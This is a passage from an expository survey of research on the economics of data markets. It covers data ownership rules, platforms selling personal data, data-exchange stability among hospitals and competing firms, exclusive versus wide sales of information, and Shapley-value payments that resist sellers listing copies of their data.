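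Customers who own their records have no such worry. A Tesla driver could sell the same driving data to Tesla and to Waymo, while holding some back for privacy. Firms would raise their prices, since customers now earn money from each purchase. In the example, firms add 4.8%, which customers earn back by selling their data. Customers still sell slightly too little data, because firms' monopoly markups push its price below its value to society.

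| Rule | Share of data sold to other firms | Yearly risk of being displaced | Welfare, compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 56% | 6.4% | 100% |
| Customers own the data | 49% | 4.8% | 99.5% |
| Firms own the data | 13% | 0.3% | 92.5% |
| Firms own it but may not sell it | 0% | 0% | 39.6% |

Welfare here combines consumption and privacy. A figure of 92.5% means people are as well off as they would be under the best rule if they consumed 7.5% less. A ban on sales reduces welfare by far the most. It protects privacy hardly any better than firm ownership, under which firms already sell very little data. Tonetti told the American Economic Association that such laws protect privacy "in a really costly way".

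Jones and Tonetti call these figures a numerical example, not a formal calibration. The figure for the ban is the least reliable. Consumption is twice as high when customers can sell their data as it is under a ban because each of the model's roughly 95,000 firms learns equally well from all the others. If only ten other firms had useful data, the same production formula would give a gain of about 11%. Jones and Tonetti say their model fits a single industry better than a whole economy. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that their conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. Bajari and colleagues found that records about other products did little to improve Amazon's forecasts, which is another reason for caution.

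The comparison between the two kinds of ownership is more robust. Across a wide range of assumptions about privacy and the risk of displacement, customer ownership was 3% to 8% ahead on average, depending on how important data is to production, and never more than 1% behind. The gap depends heavily on how much selling data raises a firm's risk of displacement. If selling all their data raised that yearly risk by one percentage point instead of 20, firms would sell about the right amount, according to the model's formula.

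Customer ownership matters in the model only because customers can't promise to sell their data to a single firm. If they could, a carmaker would offer each buyer a discount in return for exclusive rights, buyers would accept, and the firm would hoard the data as before. Jones and Tonetti suggest that a law against exclusive contracts could prevent this. Without such a law, giving customers ownership might change little, since a company could put an exclusive license into the terms that customers accept when they buy.

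### When a platform decides what sellers learn

Even both rules together might not be enough. *Competitive Markets for Personal Data* (Galperti, Liu and Perego, 2024) studies consumers who own their data and sell it at competitive prices to an online platform. The platform decides what to tell a merchant about each shopper, and the merchant then sets its prices. Jones and Tonetti leave out this use of data, in which a person's record affects what people pay.

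Suppose 100 shoppers would pay up to \$10 for a product that costs nothing to make, and 300 would pay up to \$20. Shoppers who keep their data and stay off the platform get something worth \$5 elsewhere. The platform gains 40 cents for every dollar shoppers save. It can help them save by showing the merchant a group with equal numbers of both kinds of shopper, without revealing who is who. The merchant then earns as much by charging everyone \$10 as by charging \$20 and losing half the group, so it is willing to charge \$10.

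For each pair of shoppers in such a group, the \$20 shopper saves \$10 and the platform gains \$4, while the pair gives up other opportunities worth \$10. The net gain is \$4 per pair, or \$400 for 100 pairs. But in a competitive market no pairs form. The \$10 shoppers save nothing at either price, so they will sell their data only for \$5 or more, and each record is worth at most \$4 to the platform. Without them, the merchant would charge the \$20 shoppers \$20, so those shoppers stay away too.

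If the outside opportunity is worth \$1 instead of \$5, too many shoppers sell. The platform pays \$4 for each \$10 shopper's record and gets all 100. All 300 of the \$20 shoppers join as well, because a one-in-three chance of saving \$10 is worth more than \$1. Only 100 of them get the low price, and the other 200 give up \$1 each and get nothing in return. This count leaves out the merchant, who earns \$20 from each of those 200. Including that profit would make their sales worthwhile in this example and the collapse in the first example worse. Galperti and colleagues report that their main results still hold in general when they count the merchant.

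In both cases, a shopper's record changes the price that other shoppers pay, and the shopper ignores this when deciding whether to sell. The problem disappears if the platform cares more about the merchant. The platform then reveals everything to the merchant, who charges each shopper the most they would pay, so no record affects anyone else's price.

Galperti and colleagues propose a data union, which collects its members' records, decides which ones to sell and shares out the money. In the first example, it would sell the records of 100 shoppers of each kind to the platform for \$400. It would pay each \$10 shopper \$5, or \$500 in total, and cover the \$100 shortfall by charging the \$20 shoppers 33 cents each, which would still leave them \$1.33 ahead on average. A government could reach the same outcome by paying the \$10 shoppers \$1 for selling their data and taxing the \$20 shoppers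 \$5. The third remedy is to let the price of a record depend on how the platform will use it.

The union works because it can coordinate its members, who may leave but can't veto the sale of their own records while they belong. A union run for the platform's benefit would sell the same records and pay members only enough to keep them from leaving, so how much members earn depends heavily on who controls the union. The union also has to be able to tell its members apart.

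This objection applies mainly to data about the people who sell it, when sellers use that data to price to them. Driving records that train a self-driving car don't determine what other drivers pay, so the case for customer ownership is stronger there. (If one person's data also reveals facts about others, its price can fall for a different reason, which Galperti and colleagues exclude by assuming that records are uncorrelated.)

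### Swapping data without money

Some organizations, including many hospitals and universities, may not trade data for profit, but they could swap it. *On the Theoretical Foundations of Data Exchange Economies* (Akrami, Garg and colleagues, 2024) models an exchange without payments. Each participant gives every other participant some fraction of its dataset, from none to all, and cares only about the data it receives. A trusted server can train everyone's models, so participants don't have to give each other the actual records.

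An exchange is core-stable if no group of participants could leave, share data only among themselves and all end up better off. When sharing is free and nobody competes, an exchange in which everybody shares everything is core-stable, because no group can offer its members anything more.

But participants may resent giving much more than they get, and Akrami and colleagues cite evidence that this holds back data sharing in public health and science. So they also require reciprocity, meaning that each participant's gain equals the credit it earns for helping others. The credit can be a Shapley value, the average amount a participant's data adds across all the orders in which the recipient could have collected its data. Reciprocity alone doesn't make an exchange useful, since an exchange where nobody shares anything is reciprocal. Akrami and colleagues prove that an exchange that is both reciprocal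 and core-stable exists whenever more data never hurts and values change without sudden jumps.

Suppose hospital A's records are worth 10 to hospital B, and B's are worth 4 to A. In the reciprocal and stable exchange, B gives A all its records and A gives B 40% of its own, so each gains 4. A wouldn't join any other deal with B, because it already has all of B's data. But B goes without the other 60% of A's records, worth 6, which A could have copied for free. If the hospitals could use money, A could share everything and B could pay for the difference. Reciprocity may persuade hospitals to take part, but here it also limits how much data they share.

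If sharing data carries a cost, such as a privacy risk, full sharing is no longer guaranteed to be stable. Song, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges*, prove that a core-stable exchange still exists if extra data brings diminishing returns and the cost of sharing rises at least in proportion to the amount shared. Without such conditions, a core-stable exchange may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

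A fair and stable data exchange can be hard to find even when one exists. Akrami and Ray Chaudhury (2026), in *The Complexity of Fair and Stable Data Exchange*, give an efficient method for datasets that overlap. It starts with everyone sharing everything, then cuts contributions until credits and gains nearly balance. When one donor gives a recipient less, the other donors' credit with that recipient never falls, because their data becomes more valuable when less of the overlapping data is available. With complements, such as tissue images and genetic data that predict a disease best together, a cut by one donor also lowers the others' credit, so correcting one imbalance can create another. Akrami and Ray Chaudhury prove that the problem with complements is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient general method is known.

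A simpler rule would have each pair swap equal numbers of records, since counting records is much easier than measuring credit. According to Akrami and Ray Chaudhury, Hakim and colleagues showed in 2026 that, under certain assumptions, a Nash equilibrium is then easy to compute. However, a hospital with rare cases would have to trade each one for a routine case.

### When the participants compete

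In all these models, one participant's gain never hurts another. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and studies firms that make similar predictions for the same customers. Two steelmakers that use the same inputs would gain little by trading them, but firms that make similar predictions have the most to learn from each other's data. They are also the most likely to lose customers to each other.

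Each firm's accuracy depends on the data it receives, and its market share depends on how its accuracy compares with that of the other firms. A group that leaves the exchange must expect the harshest response, in which the remaining firms share all their data with each other and none with the group. An exchange is core-stable if no group could raise every member's market share by leaving, even with that response.

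Suppose all customers go to the most accurate firm, and firms that tie for first place split the market equally. Tang and colleagues prove that a core-stable exchange then always exists, as long as more data never lowers accuracy and accuracy changes without jumps. Take three identical firms whose accuracy equals the amount of data they get from others. Firms 1 and 2 swap everything, exclude firm 3 and get half the market each. Firm 3 can't use its data to offer firm 1 a deal that both prefer, because firm 1 gains only if it beats firm 3, and then firm 3 still has no customers. Sharing among all three firms isn't stable, because any two could leave and raise their market shares from a third to a half each.

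The proof considers groups that could match or beat everyone outside them in accuracy, and uses the one whose members would each get the largest share. If several offer the same share, it uses the biggest. No rival group can win over any of these members, because none can offer them more. A rival group made up only of outsiders can't be more accurate, and if it could be equally accurate, the proof would have merged the two groups.

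With ten identical firms, six share data among themselves and so do the other four. Each of the six learns from five others and each of the four from only three, so the six split the market and get 16.7% each. If five of them dropped the sixth to try for 20% each, it could join the other four, who would welcome it. The two groups of five would then tie, and every firm would have 10%.

This kind of stability limits how widely data is used. Four of the ten firms get none of the winners' data, although copying it would cost nothing, and customers get predictions based on five other firms' data instead of nine.

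### Lopsided deals

In most markets a less accurate firm keeps some customers, perhaps because they like its brand or design. Tang and colleagues therefore also consider markets where a firm's share is proportional to its accuracy, or to its accuracy raised to some power. If share is proportional to accuracy, firm 3 can break up the pair by offering firm 1 its entire dataset in return for 20% of firm 1's data. Firm 1 drops firm 2 and reaches an accuracy of 1, while firm 3 has 0.2 and firm 2 has 0. Firm 1's market share rises from 50% to 83%, and firm 3's from nothing to 17%. When all customers went to the best firm, firm 3 had no reason to make this offer, because a small improvement would not have won it any customers.

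Tang and colleagues prove that a market of three or more identical firms like these has no core-stable exchange, and that even an approximately stable one may not exist. Full sharing comes closest to stability, since under any other exchange some group could gain at least as much, proportionally, by leaving. With three firms, two can leave a full exchange and raise their market shares by half. With ten, seven can leave and each raise its share from 10% to 12.5%. As the number of firms grows, the proportional gain from leaving approaches 20.7%, or 33% if market share depends on the square of accuracy. The firms that leave would make these gains even if the others responded as harshly as possible.

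The result depends on the market having a fixed size. The firms' shares always add up to 100%, so no exchange can benefit every firm, and all the benefit of better predictions goes to customers. If better predictions also brought in new customers, firms could gain more from full sharing, and it might be stable in some markets where it is now unstable.

Lopsided deals lose their appeal if each group has to split its combined revenue equally among its members. In the example with three firms, firms 1 and 3 would take the whole market but each get half, which is what firm 1 already had. Tang and colleagues prove that a core-stable exchange always exists under this rule. They build it by picking the group with the highest revenue per member, then repeating the step with the remaining firms.

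The rule restores stability but does not spread the data to everyone. With ten identical firms and market shares proportional to accuracy, it produces a group of seven firms with 12.5% of the market each and a group of three with about 4% each. Competitors that pool their revenue and divide it equally would also look a lot like a cartel, and would have little reason to compete on anything else.

### How easily firms could find a stable exchange

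The proof that a stable exchange exists in markets where the best firm takes everything doesn't give a practical way to find one. Tang and colleagues prove that approximating the solution to the proof's optimization problem arbitrarily closely is computationally hard. They therefore tested a simple shortcut that starts with all the firms, repeatedly removes the least accurate one, and keeps the smallest group it finds that can still beat any group of outsiders.

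The researchers built their test markets from California housing data. Each of 12 firms held some of the records for one of three sets of features. One set, for example, included income and the age of the houses, and another covered location. Every firm wanted to predict house prices, which required all three sets, and its accuracy depended on whichever set it had least of. The shortcut found a core-stable exchange in all 30 of these markets. In 200 other markets, where the researchers set the usefulness of the data at random, it found one 89% of the time. The shortcut took less than 0.015 seconds even with 30 firms.

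These percentages measure how often the shortcut works. The theorem guarantees that a stable exchange also exists in the 11% of random markets where the shortcut failed. The tests don't cover the markets with lopsided deals, and the researchers calculated accuracy from a formula instead of training a model for each exchange.

The housing example also shows that a stable exchange may spread little data. If all the records are equally useful, six of the 12 firms can win the market by recruiting all four owners of one set of features and one owner of each of the other two. The other six firms then lack one set and can't make predictions. Each winner's accuracy is limited because it has only one firm's records for two of the sets, a quarter of what it would have if all 12 firms shared.

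## When selling to fewer buyers beats selling to all

Because copies are free, turning away a paying buyer makes sense only if the sale would harm someone else, such as another buyer or a seller that competes with the buyer. Whether selling to fewer buyers is better also depends on whose gains count. Sellers care about revenue, buyers about what they have left after paying, and the buyers' customers about prices and quality. Jones and Tonetti's case for spreading data widely includes all three groups, while most models that favor selling to fewer firms leave out the buyers' customers.

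### How strong competition has to be

*Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues, 2023) studies online merchants that each choose which of two products to show a shopper. A platform knows which one the shopper wants and can sell that information. Merchant $i$ earns its profit margin $v_i$ if it shows the right product. It also loses a fraction $a/(n-1)$ of $v_i$ for each of its $n-1$ rivals that shows the right product, whether or not its own choice is right. The number $a$ measures the strength of competition. At $a = 0$, rivals' choices don't affect a merchant's profit, and at $a = 1$, a merchant earns nothing if all of them show the right product.

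Informing merchant $i$ therefore adds $v_i$ to welfare and costs each rival $a/(n-1)$ of its own margin. Welfare is highest if the platform informs merchant $i$ whenever

$$v_i \ge \frac{a}{n-1} \sum_{j \ne i} v_j.$$

This is the rule from Agarwal and colleagues' auction, applied to harm that is proportional to the victim's margin.

Suppose two merchants have margins of 10 and 6. At $a = 0.5$, informing the high-margin merchant earns it 10 and costs its rival 3, while informing the low-margin merchant earns it 6 and costs its rival 5, so the platform should inform both. At $a = 1$, the costs to the rivals rise to 6 and 10, so the platform should inform only the high-margin merchant. Informing the low-margin merchant stops being worthwhile above $a = 0.6$, and above about 1.67 the platform should inform neither.

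Suppose a merchant guesses right half the time without the platform's help. The platform knows both margins, and it threatens to inform a merchant's rival if the merchant turns down its offer.

| Strength of competition | Whom the platform informs | Platform's revenue | Merchants' total after paying | Merchants' total if there were no platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | Both | 8 | 0 | 4 |
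| 1 | High-margin merchant only | 10 | −8 | 0 |
| 2 | Neither | 16 | −24 | −8 |

At $a = 1$ the high-margin merchant pays 5 for the information and another 5 to keep its rival uninformed. In the last row, each merchant pays only to keep the other uninformed. The threat determines what each merchant keeps, so that amount is the same whichever of them the platform informs. Serving fewer merchants therefore helps only the platform, and whenever the merchants compete at all, they would be better off if the platform didn't exist.

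The shoppers aren't in the table. They would presumably prefer both merchants to show them the right product.

When the platform doesn't know the margins, stronger competition still raises revenue and lowers welfare, according to calculations in *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (2022), an earlier version of the paper.

### Buyers who can ignore advice

In Bonatti and colleagues' model, the platform can stay silent or recommend the wrong product to a merchant whose success would do more harm than good. But merchants can ignore the advice, which limits how exclusive the information can be.

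Suppose each margin is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 24. At $a = 1$, the welfare rule would give a merchant with a margin of 6 the right advice only when its rival's margin is below 6, which is a quarter of the time. The merchant would do better by always doing the opposite. It will follow the advice only if the advice is right at least half the time, as often as a guess would be. Bonatti and colleagues prove that the platform does the least damage by giving the extra correct advice when the rival's margin is low, which in this example means below 12.

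With margins of 10 and 6, both merchants now get the right advice at $a = 1$, and welfare is 0. Welfare would be 4 if the low-margin merchant followed wrong advice.

Stronger competition makes the problem worse. Informing a low-margin merchant then does more harm, so the ideal rule would mislead it more often, but the merchant will tolerate no more wrong advice than before. In the example, this limit affects merchants with margins below $12a$, which is a quarter of them at $a = 0.5$ and half at $a = 1$. Between those values, the average welfare loss rises from about 2% to 12.5%.

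The limit can also restrain a revenue-maximizing platform, which applies the same rule to virtual values. These are $2v - 24$ here, or −4 and −12 for the two merchants. At $a = 0.5$, the platform would prefer to inform only the high-margin merchant, although welfare is higher if both know. But merchants will follow its advice only if it is right often enough, so the platform informs both.

This part of the model fits advertising platforms better than sellers of training data, who deliver records rather than recommendations. But a firm that can't buy the records still has its own data, and the better that data is, the less an exclusive sale is worth. If merchants could guess right 80% of the time, the platform in the table would earn 4 rather than 10 from the exclusive sale at $a = 1$.

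### Competing on price or on output

In *Information Sale and Competition* (2019), Bimpikis, Crapis and Tahbaz-Salehi study a seller of demand forecasts whose customers compete with each other. Suppose ice cream makers learn from the forecast that a hot summer is coming. If they compete on price, each wants to charge more, and can do so more easily if its rivals also raise their prices. The forecast is worth more to each firm when the others also have it. If they compete on output, they all produce more, and the extra supply pushes the price down, which makes the forecast worth less to each firm.

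Bimpikis and colleagues prove that when firms compete on price, the seller should sell its best forecast to every firm. If the forecast is twice as precise as what each firm already knows, the seller can earn up to 44% more than it would from firms that don't compete. Some of that extra money may come from the firms' customers, who pay more when every firm raises its price in response to the same forecast.

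When firms compete on output, whether the seller should serve all of them depends on how strongly they react to each other. Bimpikis and colleagues measure this by how many units a firm cuts from its own output when its rivals' average output rises by one unit. The seller should serve every firm unless this number exceeds one plus the ratio of the forecast's precision to the precision of what a firm already knows. If the forecast is twice as precise, the cutoff is 3. As a rough guide, seven firms selling identical products react about this strongly, since each cuts half a unit for every unit its six rivals add in total, or three units when each rival adds one.

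Beyond the cutoff, the seller can serve fewer firms or add noise to the forecast, and it earns the same profit either way. The table shows profits as percentages of what the seller would earn if its customers didn't compete.

| Strength of reaction | Share of firms to serve with the full forecast | Or precision to sell to everybody, as a share of the full precision | Profit from selling the full forecast to all | Best profit |
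|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 60% | 33% | 14.1% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 30% | 13% | 5.3% | 7.5% |
| 20 | 15% | 6% | 1.7% | 3.8% |

Restricting sales more than doubles the seller's profit in the last row, but the profit is still small. Competition hurts the seller here, whereas it helps Bonatti and colleagues' platform. The results differ because, in the model of Bimpikis and colleagues, a firm that buys nothing earns the same whether or not its rivals are informed, so the seller can't threaten it with sales to its rivals.

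Older research examines whether competitors should share what they know about demand or costs. Raith (1996) built a general model that covers nearly all the earlier ones, and found that a few simple principles determine when firms gain by sharing. Currarini and Feri (2007), in *Bilateral Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, use that model to study firms that compete on output and face uncertain demand. They find that such firms share nothing if they can only share with the whole industry, but that some share if pairs of firms can make exclusive agreements and there are enough firms. The survey *Information sharing in oligopoly* compares information shared in this way to a club good, which only members can use.

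The seller has to know what its customers will use the data for, as well as whether they compete on price or output. The firms in Liu and colleagues' model also compete on price, but they use data to cut their costs, so it is worth less to each firm when its rivals have it too. A shared demand forecast instead makes it easier for firms to raise prices together, because they all have the same information.

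### Sellers and intermediaries with their own stake

An online retailer that hosts other merchants may have demand data that would help them choose what to stock, but it also competes with them. *Selling Information to a Competitor* (Falconer, Ratha and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the seller loses a fixed amount for every dollar the buyer gains from better decisions. If that loss is a dollar or more, the seller should keep its data. If it is less, there is a price at which both gain.

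Suppose a correct stocking decision is worth \$1,000 to a merchant, and merchants' estimates of the chance that demand will be high are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If a retailer doesn't compete with the merchants and charges them all one price for its data, its best price is \$250. Half of the merchants buy at that price, namely those who are less than 75% sure of their decision. If the retailer does compete with them, and loses 50 cents for every dollar a merchant gains from the data, its best price is \$333 and only a third buy.

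*A Game-Theoretic Principle for Pricing Data as a Commodity* also prices a sale between competitors. The seller should accept no less than it loses from the sale, and the buyer will pay no more than it gains. Competition between the two matters less in a larger market, so some trades work only there.

Companies that buy personal data to resell it care about exclusivity for another reason. *Competing Data Intermediaries* (Ichihashi) models several such intermediaries buying from the same consumer. Suppose a retailer would pay 10 for the consumer's record and use it to charge the consumer 3 more. If only one intermediary could hold the record, intermediaries would bid up to 10 for it. But the consumer can sell it to all of them. If one offers 3 and another offers 4, the consumer accepts both. The two intermediaries then undercut each other until the retailer pays nothing, and the second loses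 the 4 it paid. Expecting this, the others stay away, and a single intermediary buys the record for 3, resells it for 10 and makes a profit of 7.

Exclusive contracts would bring back the bidding, and the consumer would get the full 10. This seems to conflict with Jones and Tonetti's suggestion of a law against exclusive contracts. But Ichihashi's model has one final user of the data, so exclusivity deprives nobody, while Jones and Tonetti's model has thousands. With many users, a consumer might earn more from an exclusive contract while everybody else loses.

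### A fee for the harm a purchase does

On the fixed-price platforms that Hossain and Chen study, buyers have no reason to consider the harm they do to each other. In the main model, the harm a buyer suffers depends only on what the others buy, so each buyer picks whatever is best for itself. The outcome is always stable, but the total harm can be as large as the model allows.

In one proposal, the platform estimates the harm buyers cause one another and charges each buyer a share $s$ of the harm it causes minus the harm it suffers. These fees always add up to zero, because the money charged to some buyers compensates the others.

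In the auction example with two phone makers, the data is worth 10 to firm A and 6 to firm B. A's purchase costs B 4, and B's purchase costs A 7. At a price of 2 and without a fee, both buy, which leaves A with 1 and B with 0. With the full fee ($s = 1$), B would pay 7 for the harm it causes, which is more than the 4 it gains from buying, so it doesn't buy. A still buys, pays B 4 in compensation and keeps 4, while B still ends up with 0. A smaller fee may not stop B from buying. At $s = 0.5$, B would pay only 3.5, which is less than its gain of 4.

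Hossain and Chen scale the payoffs so that no buyer's purchase causes more than 1 unit of harm in total. With $n$ buyers, the fee keeps their combined payoff at most $n(1-s)$ below the best possible, plus an allowance for errors in the platform's estimates. With 100 buyers, accurate estimates and $s = 0.9$, the shortfall is at most 10. This guarantee is strong if the data is worth a lot to most buyers, but weak if the best possible total is only 15.

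If the harm depends on what both firms buy, there may be no stable outcome. Suppose two hedge funds can each afford one of two equally useful datasets. The large fund loses money if the small one has a dataset it lacks, and the small fund loses money if both trade on the same data. The large fund would then keep switching to match the small one, which would keep switching away. Hossain and Chen prove that some markets don't even have an approximately stable outcome.

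A fee with $s = 0.5$ solves this. Each member of a pair then bears exactly half of the harm they do each other, so the two funds no longer disagree about which outcomes are bad. If the platform estimates the harm accurately, there is always a stable outcome with a shortfall of at most $n/2$.

In simulations on a dataset derived from AWS Data Exchange, nearly all the possible improvement in the main model had occurred by $s = 0.6$. The exchange doesn't record how much buyers harm each other, so the simulated harms presumably rest on assumptions.

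The guarantees also count only the buyers' payoffs, so payments to sellers appear as losses. In the phone example, the fee cuts the seller's revenue from 4 to 2. A seller that can reach its customers directly has a reason to leave the platform, and so does a buyer like B.

### Evidence from financial data

Nearly all of these results come from theoretical models. The closest empirical evidence comes from finance, where traders use data to bet against each other. *Open Data and Financial Market Quality* (Cong, Li and Zheng, 2025) combines a model of data sales to traders with a study of a Chinese antitrust case.

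In the model, a single seller of data on an asset's value earns the most by selling to one trader. Selling to two brings in about 6% less in total, and selling to ten over 40% less, because competition among the traders reduces their profits. Everyone else who relies on the market price would prefer wide sales, because the price reflects half of the information in the data when one trader has it and 91% when ten do.

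If a second seller offers equivalent data, every trader gets it. In a large market, a 1% increase in the number of buyers lowers the price of the data by about 1.5%, so a single seller loses revenue by selling to more buyers. A seller with half the market bears only half of the loss from the lower price, so it gains by selling more. Restricting sales therefore works only if nobody else sells equivalent data.

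Competition between sellers also spreads data about other people's orders, which helps traders profit from those orders but doesn't help them judge what the asset is worth. A single seller of both order data and data about the asset's value would withhold the order data, since it makes the other data less valuable. Competing sellers release both, which can make the market less liquid, meaning that a trade of a given size moves the price more. If the order data removes half of the uncertainty about those orders, competition makes the market less liquid with five or fewer potential traders and more liquid with six or more.

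In March 2023, Chinese regulators ended an agreement that had made one company the only platform with real-time data from all six major bond brokers. Cong and colleagues compared bonds that the broker in that agreement had covered with bonds it had never covered. After the change, prices of the covered bonds moved closer to model-based valuations, but the bonds traded less, and both effects fit the theory.

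This is one episode in one market, and the exclusive agreement was between a broker and a data company, not between a data seller and its final customers. The study measures what happened to bond trading but not what traders would have paid to keep the data from their rivals, which a seller would need to know.

For training data, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. If a better model mostly wins customers from competitors, $a$ may be close to 1, and a seller may do best with a single buyer. If it mostly brings in new customers, $a$ is close to 0, and the seller should sell to every buyer. Nobody seems to have measured how much an AI developer loses when a competitor trains on the same data. Liu and colleagues found that sellers offer slightly more licenses when their likely buyers compete closely, but this is at best indirect evidence.

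A direct comparison would need one buyer's offers for both exclusive and non-exclusive rights to the same dataset. The difference between the two offers would show how much the buyer would pay to keep the data from its competitors.

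## Whether sellers can be paid for their contribution when copies are free

After a logistics company pays for a forecast, the platform has to divide the money among the shops whose counts went into it. The company paid for accuracy and didn't bid on each shop's data separately, so its payment doesn't show how much each shop contributed. The platform could remove one shop's data, refit the model and pay the shop for the drop in accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues reject this method because it fails when data overlaps. If two shops sell identical counts, removing either one changes nothing, so neither shop gets paid, even though removing both might make the forecast worthless.

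Complementary data causes the opposite error. In the earlier shopping-center example, the logs of people entering and leaving are worth 12 together and nothing separately. Removing either log loses the whole 12, so the platform would owe the two shops 24 in total but receive at most 12.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, avoids both errors. Imagine that the platform adds features to the model one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the accuracy it adds when its turn comes, averaged over every possible order. With $M$ features, and $G(T)$ for the accuracy gain from a set $T$ of features, the value of feature $m$ is

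$$\psi_m = \sum_{T \not\ni m} \frac{|T|!\,(M-|T|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[G(T \cup \{m\}) - G(T)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $T$ come before $m$.

Suppose shops A and B sell identical counts and shop C sells different ones. Any one shop's counts improve a forecast by 12 percentage points, and C's counts combined with A's or B's improve it by 18.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
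|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 8 |

The platform would divide the money in the ratio 5:5:8. If it instead paid each shop for the points lost when that shop's data was removed, C would get credit for 6 points and the other two shops would get nothing.

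Shapley proved that only this rule has all four of the following properties. The shares add up to the total (balance), and two features that always add the same amount get equal shares (symmetry). A feature that never adds anything gets nothing. If the platform pools two tasks, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the separate tasks (additivity), so sellers receive the same total whether the platform pays after every forecast or once a month.

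Computing the formula exactly requires the accuracy of every possible set of features, which for 50 shops means fitting about $10^{15}$ models. Agarwal and colleagues instead average the gains over random orders. By a standard statistical bound, about 1,500 orders put all 50 shares within 5 percentage points of their true values 95% of the time. (The paper's own formula gives about 36,900, more than necessary.) But the 50 shares average at most 2 points each, so an error of 5 is far too large. Getting within half a point takes about 152,000 orders and 7.6 million model fits. These are worst-case figures, and a platform could probably stop much sooner. It can also do the work overnight, because buyers don't have to wait for it.

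### Listing the same file twice

Sellers can exploit Shapley value payments by copying their data. If A and B are the only sellers and their files are identical, each gets half the money. If A lists its file again under another name, there are three identical listings and each earns a third, so A collects two thirds. If A adds nine copies instead of one, it collects 91%. B has the same incentive to copy.

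A can gain by listing a copy even if nobody else has the same data. If only A and C sell, they get 9 points each. If A lists a copy, its two listings get 10 points in total and C gets 8, because A's data has two chances to come before C's, when it adds the most. Copying lowers a seller's total when the datasets are complements. The shops with the entrance and exit logs get 6 points each, but a shop that lists its log twice gets only 4 in total, because one of its listings is more likely to come first, when there is nothing to combine it with.

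Sellers gain proportionally the most from copying their data when many others have similar data. If 100 shops have identical files and the money is split equally among listings, a shop that lists its file twice raises its share from 1/100 to 2/101, nearly doubling its income.

Agarwal and colleagues respond with a penalty for similarity. The platform measures how alike each pair of features is, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. One such measure is the cosine of the angle between the two columns of numbers. If $s_{mj}$ is the similarity between features $m$ and $j$, the platform pays feature $m$

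$$\psi_m \, e^{-k \sum_{j \ne m} s_{mj}}.$$

With $k = \ln 2$, the value in their theorem, each identical listing halves the share.

| Rule and listings | A gets | B gets | Not paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, one listing each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley value, A adds a copy | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| With the penalty, one listing each | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| With the penalty, A adds a copy | 1/6 | 1/12 | 3/4 |

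Copying now costs A a third of its income and B two thirds, although B has done nothing wrong. A shop that wanted to drive a rival off the platform could therefore take away \$2 of the rival's income for every \$1 it gave up.

The choice of $\ln 2$ comes from the worst case for the platform, in which a copy doesn't dilute the seller's original share. A seller with $c$ extra copies then has $c+1$ shares, and the penalty multiplies each by $1/2^c$. Since $(c+1)/2^c$ is never more than 1, the seller can't gain. Agarwal and colleagues prove that any penalty based on total similarity must also prevent a gain in this case. A weaker penalty that divides each share by one plus the total similarity would make copying unprofitable for A in the example, cutting its income from 1/4 to 2/9. But among 100 identical shops, a copy would still nearly double its owner's income.

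The penalty also sharply reduces payments to honest sellers whose data are similar. Ten shops on the same street, with a similarity of 0.5 between each pair, would keep only 4.4% of their Shapley values. The theorem covers only exact copies. A shop could list the logarithm of its counts, which a similarity measure would score as partly new even though a decision tree can use it exactly as well as the counts. If the platform keeps the money it doesn't pay out, it earns more when its sellers' data are more alike.

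### Paying out everything or stopping copies

Agarwal and colleagues prove that a platform that can't identify its sellers can't simultaneously pay out all the revenue, pay equally for identical files, and prevent sellers from earning more by listing copies. Suppose A and B sell identical files, so each gets half the revenue. If A lists a second copy, the platform can't distinguish this from a third seller joining with the same file. To meet the first two conditions, it has to pay a third for each listing, so A gets two thirds.

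The stated conflict between full payout and resistance to copying also depends on equal pay for identical listings. A platform could pay out all the money and deter copying by paying only the first seller to list each file. That would be harsh on B, which counted its own visitors and happened to join a day later.

A platform that knows who its sellers are can treat A's two listings as one and pay each shop half. It then has to detect sellers that register under several names, which is easier with hospitals than with anonymous accounts.

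### Charging for every listing

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) proposes a market that makes copying expensive. Its participants, such as hospitals, both supply data and want a model. For each registration, a participant must submit a prediction task and pay for the improvement it gets on that task. A hospital that registers again with copied data therefore pays twice for the same improvement. The platform then shares out all the money.

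The fee alone doesn't always prevent copying. Suppose hospital A's data gives an accuracy gain of 0.80 on its own, hospital B's gives 0.20, and together they give 0.85. At \$100 per unit of accuracy, A pays \$5 for its improvement and B pays \$65. If the platform divides the \$70 by Shapley values based on accuracy, A nets about \$54.70. If A also registered a copy of its data as a separate participant, it would pay another \$5 but net about \$56.20.

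Ohrimenko and colleagues therefore apply the Shapley value to a different measure of a group's value: the accuracy of its joint model plus every member's improvement over working alone. A copy adds nothing to the joint model's accuracy and only its owner's small improvement to the rest. In the example, A now nets \$43.50 if it registers once and \$37.70 if it registers twice.

Unlike the similarity penalty, this rule pays out all the money. Ohrimenko and colleagues object that the penalty cuts honest sellers' pay, but their own rule also cuts A's pay by \$11 even if A never copies. That money goes to B, because the new measure gives B credit for how much it needed help.

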